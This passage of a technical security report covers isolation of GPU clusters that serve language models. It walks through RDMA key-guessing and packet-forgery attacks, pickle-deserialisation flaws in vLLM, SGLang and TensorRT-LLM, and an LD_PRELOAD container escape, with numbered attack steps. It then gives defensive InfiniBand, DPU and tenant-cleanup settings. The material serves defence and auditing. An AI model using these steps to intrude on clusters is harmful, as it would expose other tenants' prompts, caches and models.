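The claim is strongest for the P_Key. Customers with root on Oracle's machines can't change their partitions, because the card's firmware enforces the partition table and the card installs only firmware with a valid signature. The neighbouring switch checks every packet again. But Oracle had to turn on the firmware protection, and an operator who uses neither that protection nor the switch check has less reason to rely on the claim.

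The claim about GUIDs is wrong, or at least badly overstated. Oracle found that root could change them, and NVIDIA's security guide says an untrusted card may report a false one. Oracle sells access to InfiniBand clusters and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. False GUIDs also weaken the P_Key, because the Subnet Manager uses GUIDs to decide which partition a card belongs to. An intruder who copies the GUID of another customer's card might be given that customer's partition without overriding any key. In the best case, Oracle says, the manager detects the duplicate and disables both cards, which cuts off an innocent customer. Operators can prevent this by configuring the manager in advance with the card that belongs on each port.

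An M_Key should stop the takeover that Schmitt described, since a switch that enforces one won't disable a port for a sender that lacks the key. NVIDIA's guide describes two ways this protection can lapse. At the lowest protection setting, a device reveals its M_Key to anyone who requests its port information. If a device reports receiving a wrong key and the manager doesn't respond within a set period, the device stops enforcing the key so that a new manager can take over. An operator can make that period infinite. Oracle also blocks management packets at each customer's card, partly to cover times when the manager is absent.

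The Q_Key check depended on software for many years. InfiniBand's specification reserves half of all Q_Keys and bars cards from letting programs choose them freely. Linux let any user choose a reserved key until Srouji (2023), an NVIDIA engineer, wrote a kernel patch that limits them to users with a particular network privilege, which root normally has. In October 2023, Haddad's *Add support to set privileged qkey parameter* gave administrators a setting that lets ordinary users choose reserved keys again.

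NVIDIA is right that root can't turn off the R_Key check, but an attacker can pass the check by guessing the key. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) found that three generations of cards from Mellanox, which NVIDIA later bought, generated R_Keys in sequence (ConnectX-3 to ConnectX-5). Because each key on those cards follows predictably from the last, guessing is easier than Schmitt had assumed from the more than four billion possible values of a four-byte key.

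### Reading a partner's memory

A guessed R_Key is most useful to an intruder whose node already has a connection to the target, because the intruder can then send ordinary read requests and get the replies. Every prefill node has such a connection to every decode node.

One further check stands in the way. A card groups connections and memory regions into protection domains, and a connection can use only the keys in its own domain. Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021), in *ReDMArk*, found that software often doesn't take advantage of this. Many of the open-source RDMA programs they examined put everything in a single protection domain, as Xing and colleagues report. The attack then goes like this:

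1. A server gives Alice and Bob separate memory regions with separate keys, but puts both of their connections in one protection domain.
2. Bob looks at his own key and works out what Alice's is likely to be. Broadcom's cards, for example, simply added 256 for each new key.
3. Bob guesses the address of Alice's region, which is easy because the usual random placement of memory doesn't apply to regions exposed over RDMA.
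4. Bob sends a read request over his own connection. The key is valid in that domain, so the card returns Alice's data.

On the example cluster, Alice and Bob would be the two decode nodes and the server would be a prefill node. *A Double-Edged Sword* notes that most RDMA storage systems register a few large memory regions instead of many small ones. If the prefill software does the same with its cache store, the key it gives to one decode node also gives access to the caches meant for the other, so the intruder might not have to guess a key.

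A node has about 1,040 GB for caches and working memory, enough for roughly 500 caches of 2 GB, and the intruder could copy all of it through eight ports in under three seconds. ReDMArk predates the systems that split prefill from decode, so its results don't show that the attack works against them. Whether it does depends on how the serving software registers memory and whether it grants read access, which a cluster that pushes caches doesn't need to do.

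### Forged packets

An intruder without a suitable connection can try to forge packets on someone else's. ReDMArk showed in 2021 that this was practical on RoCE for an attacker with root. The project page by Taranov and Rothenberger lists ten weaknesses behind its attacks, including predictable keys, predictable connection numbers and the lack of encryption. A forger also needs the right sequence number, which has only 24 bits. According to Xing and colleagues, an attacker could try every value in 10 seconds on Mellanox cards and 23 seconds on Broadcom cards.

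NeVerMore extended the attack in 2022. An ordinary user on the same machine as the victim could now carry it out, and it worked on InfiniBand as well as RoCE. It has three steps:

1. The attacker creates a connection aimed at the same remote endpoint as the victim's connection. None of the cards that Taranov and colleagues tested refused the duplicate.
2. The attacker guesses the endpoint's connection number. The researchers tested 31 cards of five models, and all of them counted upwards from a fixed starting value no higher than 1,536.
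3. The attacker sends a packet with each of the 16.8 million possible sequence numbers, which took 1.6 seconds on a 25 Gb/s card. One of them matches. If the attacker sends the full set, the counter ends up where it began and the victim may not notice anything.

The receiving card can't tell the difference because RDMA packets don't include the sender's connection number. They include only the receiver's.

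An attacker on another machine needs root on that machine, because the packets must also carry the victim's address. On RoCE, the attacker can assign the victim's IP address to their own card. On InfiniBand, the attacker needs the victim's LID, which most people believed only the Subnet Manager could set. Schmitt had tried to change a LID by editing a system file and failed. Taranov and colleagues changed the LID every time they tried on their cluster, using the diagnostic tool Schmitt had used against the Subnet Manager. The Subnet Manager corrected the address after several seconds, but by then they could already have started sending forged packets.

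Forging is better suited to tampering than to reading, because the remote card sends its replies to the real connection and the attacker doesn't receive them. Taranov and colleagues had to keep resetting their forged connections, which never got acknowledgements and stalled after 128 packets. As ordinary users, they rewrote blocks on a remote networked disk and replaced the data that another program received from a disk read. On an inference cluster, the equivalent would be altering a KV cache to change an answer, which NeVerMore doesn't test.

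Encrypting traffic between machines doesn't necessarily stop a user on one of them from forging packets. IPsec is a standard way to encrypt traffic between two IP addresses. Taranov and colleagues set it up between two ConnectX-6 Dx cards and ran the attack as an ordinary user who didn't have the encryption keys. The attack worked because the card applies one set of rules to everyone on the machine, so it encrypted the forged packets along with the genuine ones, and the receiving card accepted both.

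IPsec does much better against an attacker on a different machine. According to Taranov and colleagues' analysis, it blocks every remote attack in NeVerMore except a fake disconnect request, which can cut a connection but can't read or change data. IPsec isn't available for native InfiniBand, so the remote attacks remain possible there.

For the same-machine attack, Taranov and colleagues assumed that the attacker and the victim shared a network card with no virtualisation between them. In the running example, the attacker might be a hijacked monitoring container with access to the same card as the serving container. Giving each container its own virtual card might stop the attack, but NeVerMore doesn't test that either.

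Fixes have been partial. Srouji's patch to Linux probably stops ordinary users from sending the fake disconnect requests, because those need a reserved Q_Key, although the patch doesn't mention NeVerMore. A full repair would require changing the standard to add the sender's connection number to every packet. Xing and colleagues use programmable switches to check where each packet really came from, but few operators have suitable switches. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) still describes RoCE's memory keys and sequence numbers as insufficient, so the basic weakness seems to remain. The DGX B200's ConnectX-7 cards are newer than any card in NeVerMore's tests, and an operator can't tell whether they behave better or worse without trying the attack.

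### Leaks through timing

An attacker who can't read any packets may still learn something from delays. When the attacker's program shares hardware with a victim's program, one can slow the other down, and the pattern of delays can reveal what the victim's program is doing. Researchers call this a side channel.

*Pythia* demonstrated a timing attack on a ConnectX-4 network card in 2019. An attacker and a victim on separate machines both used the memory of a third machine. The third machine's card kept recently used records in its own small, fast memory, so it responded faster to requests for data that had just been accessed. By timing its own requests, the attacker's machine could infer which stored items the victim had accessed, but not what they contained. On the example cluster, an intruder on one decode node might learn which cache blocks the other decode node had just fetched from a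 prefill node.

Containers that share a card through SR-IOV, which divides one card into several virtual ones, are similarly exposed. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) explains that they share the card's internal caches and processing pipelines, with no partition between them. The paper exploits this only to slow down other containers, not to read their data.

GPU links leak in the same way. In *Beyond the Bridge* (2024), two programs without special privileges ran on separate V100 GPUs joined by NVLink. The sender kept the link busy to signal a 1 and left it idle to signal a 0. The receiver's measurement took about 68,000 clock cycles for a 1 and 28,000 for a 0, and this difference let the programs pass the message "Hello,NVLink!". The two programs were cooperating, so this method can send data out of an isolated program. At a clock speed of about 1.5 GHz, it could carry at most about 4 KB a second,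 and 400 GB of weights would take more than three years.

Spying on a program that isn't cooperating is harder. *NVBleed* (2025) describes a spy that copies data in one direction across an NVLink connection while the victim's data moves in the other. On the first two versions of NVLink, the spy saw consistent delays once the competing transfers exceeded 256 bytes. From these delays, the spy can tell when the victim moves data and roughly how much, and may be able to infer what kind of work the victim is doing.

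The V100, from 2017, uses the second version of NVLink and the B200 uses the fifth, so the measurements may not apply to the B200. All of these GPU attacks also require the attacker to run code on a GPU linked to the victim's. In the running example, one model occupies all eight GPUs of a node, so an attacker running code there would already be inside the serving software or have root, and could read the data directly. The risk is more serious for a provider that rents the GPUs of one server to different customers.

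### What each attacker can see

In the table, "own traffic" means everything the compromised node sends and receives, including the prompts and KV caches it handles in normal operation.

| Attacker's position | Network | What the attacker can see | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch-only attacker | Any | No RDMA traffic | Follows from how the attack works |
| Inside the serving container | RoCE or InfiniBand | The serving process's own prompts, caches and answers | Follows from normal operation |
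| Same, with a connection to another node | RoCE or InfiniBand | Possibly other caches in that node's memory | ReDMArk describes the method; its tests predate split prefill and decode |
| Ordinary user who shares the victim's network card | RoCE or InfiniBand | Little, but can forge packets | NeVerMore demonstrated forgery, including through IPsec on RoCE |
| Root on one node | RoCE or InfiniBand | The node's own traffic | Schmitt describes capture on InfiniBand |
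| Root on one node of a flat Ethernet segment | RoCE | Possibly other nodes' traffic, by giving false addresses | An established attack on ordinary traffic; NeVerMore doesn't test it on RoCE |
| Root on one node, with a poorly protected Subnet Manager | InfiniBand | Possibly other nodes' traffic, by changing routes | Schmitt describes the takeover but didn't redirect traffic |
| Mirrored port or cable tap | RoCE or InfiniBand | Every header, memory key and payload on that link | Follows from the plaintext format |
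| Control of a switch | RoCE or InfiniBand | All traffic that passes through the switch | Follows from the plaintext format |
| Control of a DPU | RoCE or InfiniBand | The node's own traffic, possibly before encryption | Follows from the DPU's position |
| Client of the same RDMA server | RDMA, tested on ConnectX-4 | Which items another client accesses, but not their contents | *Pythia* demonstrated it |
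| Program on a linked GPU | NVLink | When another program moves data, and roughly how much | *NVBleed* measured it on the first two versions of NVLink |

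## How serving software lets an attacker move between nodes

An attacker on one GPU node can sometimes take over a neighbour by sending it a message over an ordinary network connection, without intercepting traffic or guessing an RDMA key. Serving processes use these connections to send each other instructions, and many accept messages from any machine that can reach the right port. If a message can also make the receiving process run code, the attacker can get whatever that process holds, including the prompts of users whose conversations never reached the first node.

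vLLM's developers describe all communication between nodes as "insecure by default" and tell operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. They list these channels:

- PyTorch Distributed, the part of the PyTorch machine-learning library that lets processes work together
- KV cache transfers
- traffic for tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, which are ways of dividing a model's work between GPUs

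PyTorch Distributed's developers left out authorisation for speed, so it accepts connections from anywhere without checks. Its TCPStore component listens on every network interface by default, so a node connected to both the frontend and backend networks accepts messages from either.

The developers haven't changed this list since older versions of the documentation, but vLLM can now also take requests through gRPC, a common system for calling functions on another machine. The gRPC port is off by default, but has no authentication or encryption when enabled. The newest documentation also describes everything in a Ray cluster as equally trusted, because anyone who can connect to Ray can run code on any of its nodes.

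On the ordinary HTTP port, vLLM's API key protects only paths that begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`. Anyone who can reach the port can call `/pause` and `/abort_requests` without a key. The same is true of `/update_weights`, a recent addition to the unprotected paths, which can change how the model behaves. In the running example, decode nodes must reach this port on the prefill nodes to forward prompts, so an intruder on a decode node could stop a prefill node from answering anyone. vLLM's developers recommend a reverse proxy that admits only listed paths. Each node needs its own proxy, because one at the edge of the cluster won't stop a neighbour that connects directly.

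vLLM loads files from its cache directories (which hold compiled code and settings, not the KV cache) without checking for tampering, and some of the file formats can run code. If several nodes share one of these directories, an intruder who can write to it from one node may be able to run code on the others without connecting to them. Each node should have its own directory, or a read-only copy from a trusted build.

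### Messages that carry instructions

When one program sends an object to another, the sender turns it into bytes and the receiver rebuilds it. The rebuilding is called deserialisation. A format such as JSON holds only data, such as text, numbers and lists. CERT/CC explains that Python's pickle format also holds instructions for rebuilding the object, which the receiver executes as it reads them. An attacker can write a pickle message whose instructions start a system command. Checking the rebuilt object doesn't prevent this, because the command has already run.

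Pickle is convenient because it handles almost any Python object, but it is safe only if every sender can be trusted. Unsafe deserialisation is one of the most common weaknesses in this kind of software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) counts 22 cases in 295 security advisories, compared with 24 of code injection, the most common type. It identifies no weakness specific to language models, so programmers already know how to avoid these flaws.

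### PyNcclPipe: a private service on every interface

PyNcclPipe was one of vLLM's ways to send the KV cache between nodes. The cache went from GPU to GPU, and a separate channel carried control messages in pickle. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* (2026) describes how an attacker could use that channel:

1. The operator gives vLLM a private address with the `--kv-ip` option and expects the service to listen only there.
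2. PyTorch's TCPStore uses that address only when it connects to other machines. It still listens on every interface.
3. An attacker who can reach any of those interfaces connects as if they were another vLLM node. The service doesn't ask for proof.
4. The attacker sends a malicious pickle message, and the receiving process runs the command inside it.

The flaw, CVE-2025-47277, affected vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, but only when the operator used PyNcclPipe with the older V0 engine. Its severity score is 9.8 out of 10. PyTorch's developers said TCPStore's behaviour was intentional, so vLLM's developers added a workaround in version 0.8.5 that forces TCPStore to listen only on the configured address.

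Red Hat scores the flaw 7.5 and rates it moderate in *CVE-2025-47277*. It argues that few operators use this configuration and that vLLM's documentation tells them to keep the service on an internal network. That argument is fair for attackers on the internet, but an intruder on another GPU node is already on the internal network, so a score of 9.8 is probably closer to the risk for clusters that used PyNcclPipe.

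The repair has the same limitation. It changes where the service listens, and the advisory doesn't mention replacing pickle. A hijacked decode node that can reach a prefill node's private address could presumably still send the malicious message. Operators who use PyNcclPipe should move to the newer V1 engine, which the flaw doesn't affect, rather than rely on the workaround.

### ZeroMQ: secondary nodes that trust the primary

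The second vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-30165, affects models too big for one node. When the V0 engine split such a model by tensor parallelism, a primary node broadcast messages to the others through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Each secondary node connected to the primary and unpickled whatever it received. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, an attacker who compromised the primary could use this to take over all the other nodes.

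An attacker could also target the secondary nodes without controlling the primary. On a flat Ethernet segment, an intruder can send false hardware addresses to redirect a secondary node's connection to their own machine. A firewall that blocks incoming connections to the secondary nodes wouldn't stop either attack, because the secondary nodes open the connection themselves and the malicious message arrives as a reply.

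OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 8.0 and lists versions 0.5.2 to 0.9.2 as affected. vLLM's developers decided not to fix it because the repair would have meant extensive changes to the V0 engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and they didn't expect many operators to split a model across machines in this way. They advised those who did to use a secure network. The record still lists 0.10.0 as a fixed version, probably because the developers were removing V0 by then. The release notes on SourceForge (2025) describe 0.9.2 as the last version with V0 intact.

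The decision not to fix the old code was reasonable for users who upgrade, and PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now offers vLLM 0.33.0. The flaw still endangers operators who have pinned an old version because it works. The running example would be safe from it even on an affected version, because each of its nodes holds the whole model.

The same broadcast channel could also leak data. The primary's socket (the endpoint that accepts connections) listened on every interface, and anyone who connected received the same messages as the secondary nodes. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* says a listener could learn users' queries, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* describes the messages as internal state that is "not useful to an attacker". Planning on Red Hat's view is safer, since the secondary nodes must get the tokens they process from somewhere.

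### The same mistake in other projects

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces several flaws of this kind to copied code. Oligo found ZeroMQ combined with pickle in serving software from Meta, NVIDIA, Microsoft and others, and some files had been copied line for line from one project to another.

The problem has outlasted vLLM's V0 engine. In March 2026 CERT/CC reported that two services in SGLang unpickled messages from anyone who could reach them. One handled image and video generation, and the other divided a model's work between machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-3060* (2026) gives the second flaw a severity score of 9.8 and lists versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9 as affected. SGLang's developers fixed both flaws in 0.5.10.

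Two months later, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described another socket with the same fault, which also listened on every interface by default. Fixing individual sockets had not ended the practice that caused the problem. When CERT/CC published the report, SGLang's developers had not responded to it and no patch was available.

NVIDIA tried a different repair in TensorRT-LLM. Versions before 1.2 unpickled data in two places, one of which handled references to model weights. Corgea describes how NVIDIA kept pickle there but added a filter that allowed only approved types of object. The first filter approved anything from PyTorch, and NVIDIA later narrowed it to a short list. In July 2026 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24233* (2026) recorded a new flaw, scored 8.4 and exploitable only with local access, in a filter that TensorRT-LLM used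 for model weights. A filter is better than nothing, but its developers have to anticipate every dangerous object. They would not need to with a format that holds only data, because it contains no instructions to filter.

### Why encryption alone wouldn't have stopped these attacks

Encryption alone would not have stopped the PyNcclPipe attack, because the attacker connects directly to the server. If vLLM had encrypted the channel without checking who was connecting, the attacker could have agreed on a key with the server, as any client does, and sent the malicious message over the encrypted connection. The server would have decrypted the message and run the command. The encryption would also have hidden the attack from network monitoring equipment.

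Encryption would not have stopped an attacker from exploiting the ZeroMQ flaw either. A compromised primary has its own valid keys, and a secondary node whose connection had been redirected would have agreed on a key with the attacker's machine. The receiver needs to authenticate the sender and treat even a genuine partner's messages as untrusted.

### What each repair achieves

An attacker's ability to move between nodes depends largely on whether they are outside the cluster's private network, on that network but not a legitimate partner, or in control of a node that the others legitimately communicate with.

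| Repair | Attacker outside the private network | Stranger on the private network | Hijacked partner node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen on one private interface | Usually blocked | Gets through | Gets through |
| Firewall rule that admits only partner nodes | Blocked | Blocked, unless they can take over a partner's address | Gets through |
| Encryption without authentication | Gets through | Gets through | Gets through |
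| One secret token for the whole cluster | Blocked | Blocked, unless they capture the token | Gets through |
| A certificate for each process | Blocked | Blocked | Gets through, but only to services it may use |
| Data-only message format | Can't run code through a message | Same | Same |

Only a message format that carries nothing but data prevents all three attackers from running code in this way. Meta switched its Llama Stack software from pickle to a JSON-based format, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ*. CERT/CC also suggests msgpack, a more compact format. The change can require rewriting a lot of code, and the code that reads the messages may still contain ordinary programming errors. A hijacked node can still send false data or a valid command to pause, so the receiver has to check the data and commands in each message.

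An operator can set `VLLM_HOST_IP` to a specific private address and then check which ports are listening. The check is needed because PyNcclPipe's option didn't do what its name suggested. KV cache transfers use port 14579 by default, so they are easy to filter by port with a firewall. The ZeroMQ broadcast socket used a random port, so OSV's *GHSA-9f8f-2vmf-885j* (2025) suggests admitting connections only from the other vLLM machines.

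On the example cluster, the two prefill nodes don't need to connect to each other, and neither do the two decode nodes, so the operator can block traffic within two of the six possible pairs of nodes. An intruder on one decode node would then have to take over a prefill node to reach the other decode node, which gives the operator another chance to notice the intrusion.

**Authentication.** Mutual TLS, or mTLS, is an encrypted connection in which both ends prove who they are. vLLM's internal channels don't support it. For operators who must follow US government rules on cryptography, the newest documentation suggests adding a sidecar that handles mTLS on the serving process's behalf. It would work like this:

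1. The operator issues each serving process its own certificate and private key, which its sidecar holds.
2. When a decode process contacts a prefill process, the two sidecars exchange certificates and prove that they hold the matching keys.
3. The prefill node's sidecar compares the name in the certificate with a list of processes that may use the service. If the name isn't there, it closes the connection.
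4. Only then does the sidecar pass a message to the serving process.

This would have stopped a stranger from using the PyNcclPipe flaw, provided the firewall blocked every way around the sidecar. It would also have stopped a redirected ZeroMQ connection, because the attacker's machine couldn't prove it was the primary, but it wouldn't have stopped a compromised primary. A sidecar also can't protect cache transfers over RDMA, which bypass the ordinary network software. Giving each node its own certificate lets the operator cut off a hijacked node without changing the other nodes' keys, and a sidecar that inspects requests can allow `/pause` from the gateway and refuse it from a decode node.

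Ray uses a simpler method, a secret token that every node and client shares. Miggo's *CVE-2025-34351* records that version 2.52 introduced the token but left it off by default, so anyone who could reach the management interface could run code on the cluster. According to Ray's documentation, the token is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. The token never expires, and Ray sends it in plaintext unless the operator adds encryption, so an eavesdropper can copy it. An intruder on any node can also read it from a file. Anyone with access to Ray can run code on every node, so the token protects the cluster from outsiders but not from a compromised member.

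## Separating tenants and nodes, and testing the separation

Authentication between serving processes works best when outsiders can't reach those processes at all. But a company that rents out GPUs usually connects many customers, or tenants, to the same switches, and sometimes puts several of them on one node.

Suppose the four nodes in the running example belong to one tenant, and a second tenant rents four more on the same switches. The provider has to keep the tenants apart even if one has root on its own machines. A company that runs a cluster for several of its own teams has to separate them too, though it can usually trust those teams more.

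### Who may share a node

The safest choice is to give each tenant whole nodes. In the example this requires no extra GPUs, because one copy of the model already uses all eight in a node. It also rules out attacks by another tenant that depend on a shared network card or on NVLink connections between GPUs in the same server.

Sharing a node is more attractive for small models that need only one or two GPUs. Workloads that belong to one owner and handle equally sensitive data can share a node in ordinary containers. Users who only send prompts can share a server too, because they don't run code on it. But if two customers can run their own container images, the provider needs stronger isolation between them than containers provide.

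A tenant with a whole node often gets root on the physical machine, including its network cards. The InfiniBand and DPU settings then matter more than they would for a tenant inside a virtual machine.

### A virtual machine around each customer's containers

All the containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel, and some of the software that starts them runs as root. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who escapes from a container inside it is still inside the virtual machine.

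Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, published in July 2025, shows how easy the first escape can be. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker builds a container image that holds a malicious library. The image also sets LD_PRELOAD, a Linux variable that makes a program load a chosen library when it starts.
2. The provider's machine prepares to run the image. The toolkit starts a helper program, called a hook, on the host to set up the GPU drivers. The hook runs with root's privileges.
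3. The hook inherits the image's variables, and its working directory is the container's file system. It therefore finds the attacker's library and loads it.
4. The library's code runs as root on the host, outside the container.

The attacker needs only the library and a three-line build file. With root on the host, they can steal or alter the models and data of every other customer on that machine. Blocking internet access doesn't help, because the attack arrives inside the image.

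NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Operators who can't upgrade can turn off the hook. According to The Hacker News (2025), Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. Many of those probably never run untrusted images, so the share at serious risk was likely smaller.

A year later, Nanos and colleagues tried a harmless version of the attack at several GPU providers, and it still worked. It gave them root only on the virtual machine that held the container. They didn't try to break out of the virtual machine, so the test doesn't show how well it would resist a determined attacker, but it did provide a second barrier when the container failed. Wiz, which had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before, recommends at least one such barrier between customers.

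### A frontend network for each tenant

Each tenant should have its own virtual network on the frontend, with its own routing table. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* explains how the company's Infra Controller, software for running a shared site, does this. The DPU in each node keeps a separate routing table for each virtual network, and a route in one table doesn't appear in another unless someone connects the two networks. When a node is between tenants, or its DPU's configuration is unknown, it stays on an administrative network that carries no tenant traffic.

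Some providers instead put all tenants on one network and rely on firewall rules to separate them. Nanos and colleagues consider this a bad design because a single mistake can expose another tenant. If an administrator forgets a firewall rule, two tenants can reach each other. Separate networks are safer because forgetting a route between them leaves the tenants isolated, and someone will report the missing connection.

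Storage needs the same separation. The testers found storage servers that didn't properly restrict access to volumes, and storage that customers could reach through the physical network underneath their virtual one.

In racks where NVLink joins GPUs in different servers, the provider must partition NVLink too. The example's nodes don't need this step, because their NVLink connections stay inside each server.

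### InfiniBand partitions and management keys

On the backend network, the provider gives each tenant a partition and makes the tenant's nodes full members of it. The default partition needs more care, because every device belongs to it so that the Subnet Manager can reach them all. Two full members of the default partition can communicate through it, whatever other partitions they are in. Limited members can communicate with the manager but not with each other.

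The partition key indicates whether a member is full or limited. According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, the default partition's key is 0xFFFF for a full member and 0x7FFF for a limited one.

NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* and *Infiniband Runbook* give the settings for a network with several tenants. These settings go in the configuration files of UFM, NVIDIA's management software for InfiniBand, and of the Subnet Manager that UFM runs.

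| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `default_membership` | `limited` | Nodes can't use the default partition to reach each other |
| `m_key_per_port` | `true` | Each device gets its own management key, so one stolen key doesn't open the rest |
| `m_key_protection_level` | `2` | A device won't reveal or change its settings without the key |
| `randomize_sa_key` | `true` | Sensitive requests to the manager's database need a random key |
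| `vs_key_enable`, `cc_key_enable`, `n2n_key_enable` | `2` | Diagnostic tools, congestion control and messages between devices need keys too |
| `sm_key` | A random number | A rogue manager can't take over through the normal handover |
| `allowed_sm_guids` | The provider's own managers | The active manager ignores takeover requests from other devices |
| `periodic_key_update` | `1440` | The manager replaces the keys every 24 hours |
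| `topoconfig_enabled` | `true` | The manager checks every link against a list of expected devices |

The runbook generates `sm_key` with the Linux shell's `$RANDOM` variable. Each use supplies only 15 random bits, and the generator isn't meant for secrets, so a cryptographic random-number tool is a better choice.

Root can change a device's GUID, its hardware identifier, and the list of expected devices is the defence against false GUIDs. UFM can generate the list by scanning the network, but the scan records whatever is connected at the time, including a card that already has a false GUID. Oracle avoids this by collecting the GUIDs in the factory and combining them with its own wiring plan.

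The provider should also stop tenants' network cards from sending subnet management packets, the messages that configure devices, by setting `SM_DISABLE=1` on every card except the manager's. An administrator can reverse this by setting the value to 0 with the same command, so a tenant with root presumably could too. A separate feature, Secure Host, locks the setting, and Oracle locks it with a private key before handing over the machine.

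SemiAnalysis's criteria, reproduced in vCluster's *AI Cloud Providers · ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide*, call for disabling management packets on each virtual card when virtual machines share a physical card.

A RoCE network uses VLANs instead of partitions. Oracle keeps a host off the backend network until the host authenticates through 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to a switch port. Oracle then configures the port for the tenant's cluster.

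Partitions can also separate one tenant's own nodes. In the running example, the operator could create four partitions, one for each pairing of a prefill node with a decode node. The two prefill nodes could then not communicate with each other, and neither could the two decode nodes. The KV-cache transfer software would have to choose the right partition for each partner, so the operator should check that it can. A simpler version uses one partition in which the prefill nodes are limited members and the decode nodes are full members, but the decode nodes could still reach each other.

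### Management ports

A server's management controller (BMC) can restart the machine and change its settings even when the operating system is off. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a list of requirements for AI clouds, requires these controllers to be on a restricted network that administrators enter through one hardened machine. The DPU has its own management controller, which belongs on that network too. Tenants shouldn't be able to log in to switches.

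UFM needs special protection because its administrator can rewrite every partition. According to the runbook, the default password is 123456 and UFM accepts a replacement of only four characters. The runbook's example access token lasts ten years. The provider should choose a much longer password, restrict who can reach UFM and replace the token regularly.

### Locking the DPU against its host

NVIDIA's BlueField cards have three modes, which NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes:

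- In NIC mode, the card acts as an ordinary network adapter. This is the default on the models that NVIDIA sells as SuperNICs.
- In DPU mode, the card's own processor controls the traffic, but the card trusts the host's administrator. This is the default on DPU models.
- In zero-trust mode, the card's processor still controls the traffic, and the host's administrator can't manage the card.

DPU mode suits a company that owns the server and runs everything on it. This mode treats the server's administrator as trusted, but on a rented server the administrator is often the tenant whose traffic the card is supposed to restrict. A tenant with root can use RShim, a private link between the host and the card's processor, to install a complete new operating system on the card.

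The provider has to set zero-trust mode from the DPU's own operating system or management controller, because the host can't set it. On the DPU, the provider runs the `mlxprivhost` tool with the `r` command to restrict the host, and adds options that turn off a debugging trace, access to hardware counters, the host's ability to claim the port, and the RShim link. According to NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, RShim stays open until someone power-cycles the machine, so a provider who skips that step may wrongly believe the link has closed.

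A SuperNIC in NIC mode doesn't support zero-trust restrictions. By default, its host can switch it to DPU mode, so the provider should also block that change.

### Traffic between pods, and the interfaces a policy misses

In a Kubernetes cluster, the provider should deny traffic between pods by default and then allow the connections each service needs. Adding `Ingress` under `policyTypes` in the outbound policy shown earlier also blocks incoming connections. In the running example, further rules would then admit the gateway and the partner nodes.

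These policies may not cover RDMA traffic, partly because they usually apply to the wrong interface. A pod starts with one network interface, and a plugin called Multus can add more. Rafay, which sells cluster-management software, describes using Multus this way as the standard approach for KV-cache transfers and other heavy GPU traffic. An ordinary network policy works only on the cluster's default interface, according to KubeVirt, a project for running virtual machines on Kubernetes.

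A newer type of policy, MultiNetworkPolicy, can cover the added interfaces, but packets may bypass the software that applies it. Red Hat supports these policies on SR-IOV networks, which give pods virtual network cards, only as a preview feature. They work only when the operating system's kernel handles the network card, not with DPDK, a toolkit that lets programs bypass the kernel. RDMA also bypasses the kernel, so the same limit very likely applies, although Red Hat's documentation doesn't mention RDMA by name.

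An operator should separate RDMA traffic with InfiniBand partitions or switch VLANs. Two pods on the same partition can still reach each other's network cards, even if the network policy forbids it.

### Wiping a machine between tenants

A departing tenant may leave data behind for the next one to find, or hidden software that spies on them. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* sets out what Infra Controller does when a tenant leaves:

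1. It restarts the node from a clean image and returns its DPU to the administrative network.
2. It erases the disks and removes the node from the tenant's InfiniBand partitions.
3. It checks that the firmware has an instruction to overwrite the main memory.
4. It checks the hardware inventory before making the node available again. The provider's own policy also decides which firmware and security-chip checks the node must pass.

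A failed disk erasure or an unfinished InfiniBand cleanup keeps the node out of use. The memory step is weaker, because it confirms the instruction to clear memory but not that the memory was cleared. The procedure also has no separate step for GPU memory, although NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds call for wiping it. In the running example, GPU memory holds the weights and KV caches.

Reinstalling firmware is optional, but Nanos and colleagues explain why it should be required. A DPU's operating system and firmware are stored on the card, so wiping the server's disks doesn't remove them. A tenant who altered an unlocked DPU could use it to spy on the next tenant. The provider should reinstall both every time, even though it slows the changeover.

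### What SemiAnalysis found

Nanos and colleagues work with SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. From April to July 2026 they extensively tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. They looked for flaws that were already public, some of them more than three years old, and told the providers what they found. Some faults revealed only the names and activity of other tenants. Others could have led to their data:

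| Fault | What the testers saw of other tenants | How far they went |
|---|---|---|
| Default InfiniBand partition still active | 532 hostnames and endpoints | They stopped there |
| No management key and faulty partitions | A list of 80 nodes on the network | No access to other tenants' data reported |
| Monitoring key that worked for every tenant | Logs and measurements, including GPU use and project names | They queried the monitoring system |
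| Shared Kubernetes control plane | Namespace names, node labels and hardware details | They ran code in a second account that they owned |
| DPU reachable from its host | Nothing reported | They confirmed that the link existed |

**The 532 endpoints.** The provider had created a partition for the testers but left the default partition's full-member key, 0xFFFF, active. The testers then used `saquery`, a standard tool, to list machines belonging to other customers and to the provider. Nanos and colleagues advised deleting the default key. NVIDIA and Oracle keep the default partition with limited membership, which is more practical because the subnet manager uses that partition.

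The finding may be older than the rest of the audit. It probably concerns a provider that Nanos and colleagues mention, whose marketing staff asked them to remove a published sentence about visible endpoints. The test behind that sentence ended in November 2025, and the provider said it had fixed the keys by the end of that year.

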